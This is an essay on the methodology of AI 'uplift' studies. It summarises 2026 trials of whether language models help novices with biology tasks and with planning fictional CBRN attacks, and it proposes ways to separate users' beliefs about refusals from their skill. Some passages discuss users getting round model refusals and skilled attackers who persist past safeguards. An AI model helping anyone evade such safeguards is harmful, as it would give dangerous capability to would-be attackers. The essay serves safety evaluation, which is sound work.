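In laboratory biology tests, participants also have to carry out the advice they get. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them a series of tasks over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models, and the models ran without safety classifiers.

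Of the people with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. So few people finished that the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers estimated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. However, the group with models tended to get further through the steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

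Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected far more people to finish the sequence, predicting 27% of those with models and 12% of the others. Experts evidently have their own theories about what novices can do with or without a chatbot, and these were too optimistic in both cases.

Hong and colleagues also measured some of the participants' beliefs. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with a model became less convinced that it did. These beliefs were about the model's usefulness rather than its rules, but they changed with experience, so researchers who measure beliefs about rules should also ask more than once.

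Many participants used only some of the models' features. For example, 40 percent never uploaded an image. They may not have known they could, or may have doubted it would help. But on the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more did no better than those who used them less, so simply getting participants to ask more questions might have achieved little.

Turning off the classifiers removed one source of blocked answers, but may not have changed what participants expected to be blocked. A participant who assumed that a question was forbidden could still have avoided asking it.

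### Expert advice, ordinary plans

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, found a similar gap between what a model could explain and what people achieved with it. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. They rated at least 19% of the model-assisted work they sampled in every area as expert-level instruction, and 69% in one area. Yet the plans improved enough to meet the study's definition of material uplift in only one area, which was not the area with the 69% rating.

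An increase in score counted as uplift only if it was at least a tenth of the scale and more than chance would explain, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. Amazon added safeguards in the area where it found uplift, and reports that the model then fell below the threshold.

Gupta and colleagues gave the model a false name so that participants couldn't apply what they had heard about a particular company's chatbot. They also tried to balance chatbot experience across the groups. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't remove the effect of a false belief. If everyone wrongly thinks that a chatbot won't discuss radiation, that belief can lower the performance only of the people who have a chatbot, and the study will underestimate how much the model could have helped.

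### How to separate belief from ability

An uplift study could directly measure participants' beliefs about the model's rules. Before the main task, researchers could show participants 20 requests and ask which ones the model would refuse. They could then send each request to the model several times in fresh conversations and score each participant on how well their predictions matched its behaviour. Since the questions might influence how people approach the main task, half of the participants should answer them only after finishing it.

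Both biology studies logged what participants typed, so researchers could count how often participants reworded a request, switched to another model or changed the subject after a refusal. The logs don't include requests that participants considered but never typed. To learn about those, researchers would need to ask participants at the end of each session what they had decided not to ask, and why. With consent, they could also keep drafts that participants deleted before sending.

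To learn whether mistaken beliefs lower the scores, researchers would have to change the beliefs. They could give a random half of the participants accurate information about which subjects the model will discuss and how much its replies vary. They could also train half of each group to write clear requests and check answers, which would produce four groups. Suppose these were the shares of participants who completed the task (all invented figures):

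| | No information about the rules | Accurate information |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained users | 20% | 32% |
| Trained users | 35% | 40% |

Information about the rules adds 12 percentage points for untrained users and 5 for trained ones. Training apparently corrected some of the same mistakes that the information corrects, perhaps because people learned during practice that they could ask about more than they thought. With only the left-hand column, researchers would have attributed the whole 15-point benefit of training to better technique.

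Such a study would need about 206 participants in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point difference, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Confirming that information helps untrained users more than trained ones would require about 1,350 in each of the four groups, or 5,400 in total. Hong and colleagues had 153 participants. Short tasks that each person could do many times would reduce the number needed, but might miss people who give up on a long project.

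Telling people that a subject is allowed may also encourage them to ask about it, even if they already knew they could. The control group should therefore get an equally friendly message about something else, such as how to save a conversation. On dangerous subjects, an accurate account of the rules might help someone evade them, so researchers should start with harmless tasks and invented restrictions.

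The most direct test would be to give all participants a model that never refuses requests on the chosen subject, but tell only half of them this. If the uninformed half asked fewer questions and did worse, actual refusals couldn't explain the difference.

The model also needs to stay the same throughout. Both biology studies added new models partway through, and a new model can have different limits, so a belief that was accurate in the first week may be wrong by the fifth. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who work on uplift studies and describes ways to deal with their practical problems, including standard task sets and version tracking. Recording the model's version would let researchers check each participant's beliefs against the limits that applied at the time.

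### Are untrained users the realistic case?

Someone could object that correcting participants' mistakes would make uplift studies less realistic. Real people hold false beliefs, give up after a refusal and ignore good advice. A study that corrects these mistakes would measure what a model could do for an ideal user rather than an ordinary one.

The objection is right for some decisions. A hospital shouldn't approve a chatbot because trained volunteers got good advice from it, since the patients won't have had that training. Approval of a product like that should depend on the results from untrained users. The other groups' results are useful mainly for working out how to improve the product.

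The objection is much weaker when a test measures how much harm a model could enable. Gupta and colleagues chose participants with some scientific education because people with none could not act on the model's instructions, and excluded experts because they wouldn't need the instructions. These limits define a realistic amount of scientific knowledge, but they don't establish how much a realistic attacker knows about chatbots. In the UK survey, about a quarter of regular users had deliberately tried to get round a refusal, so even an ordinary sample should include people who don't accept a refusal as final. An attacker also has a stronger motive to keep trying than a participant who is paid by the hour.

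An average success rate can hide a small group of people who account for many of the successes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 out of 1,000 potential attackers are skilled with chatbots and succeed half the time, while the other 980 succeed 1% of the time. The average success rate is about 2%, but about half of the successes come from the skilled 20. A study that gave a model to 75 people chosen at random from the 1,000 would have about a 21% chance of including none of the skilled attackers.

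Users' beliefs can also change much faster than models do. Someone who thinks a topic is forbidden can learn otherwise from a friend in a minute, while a company may sell the same model for months. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because novices will probably get better at using these tools. If untrained users do badly with a model and trained users do well, the model is safe only as long as the people who would misuse it don't learn to use it well.
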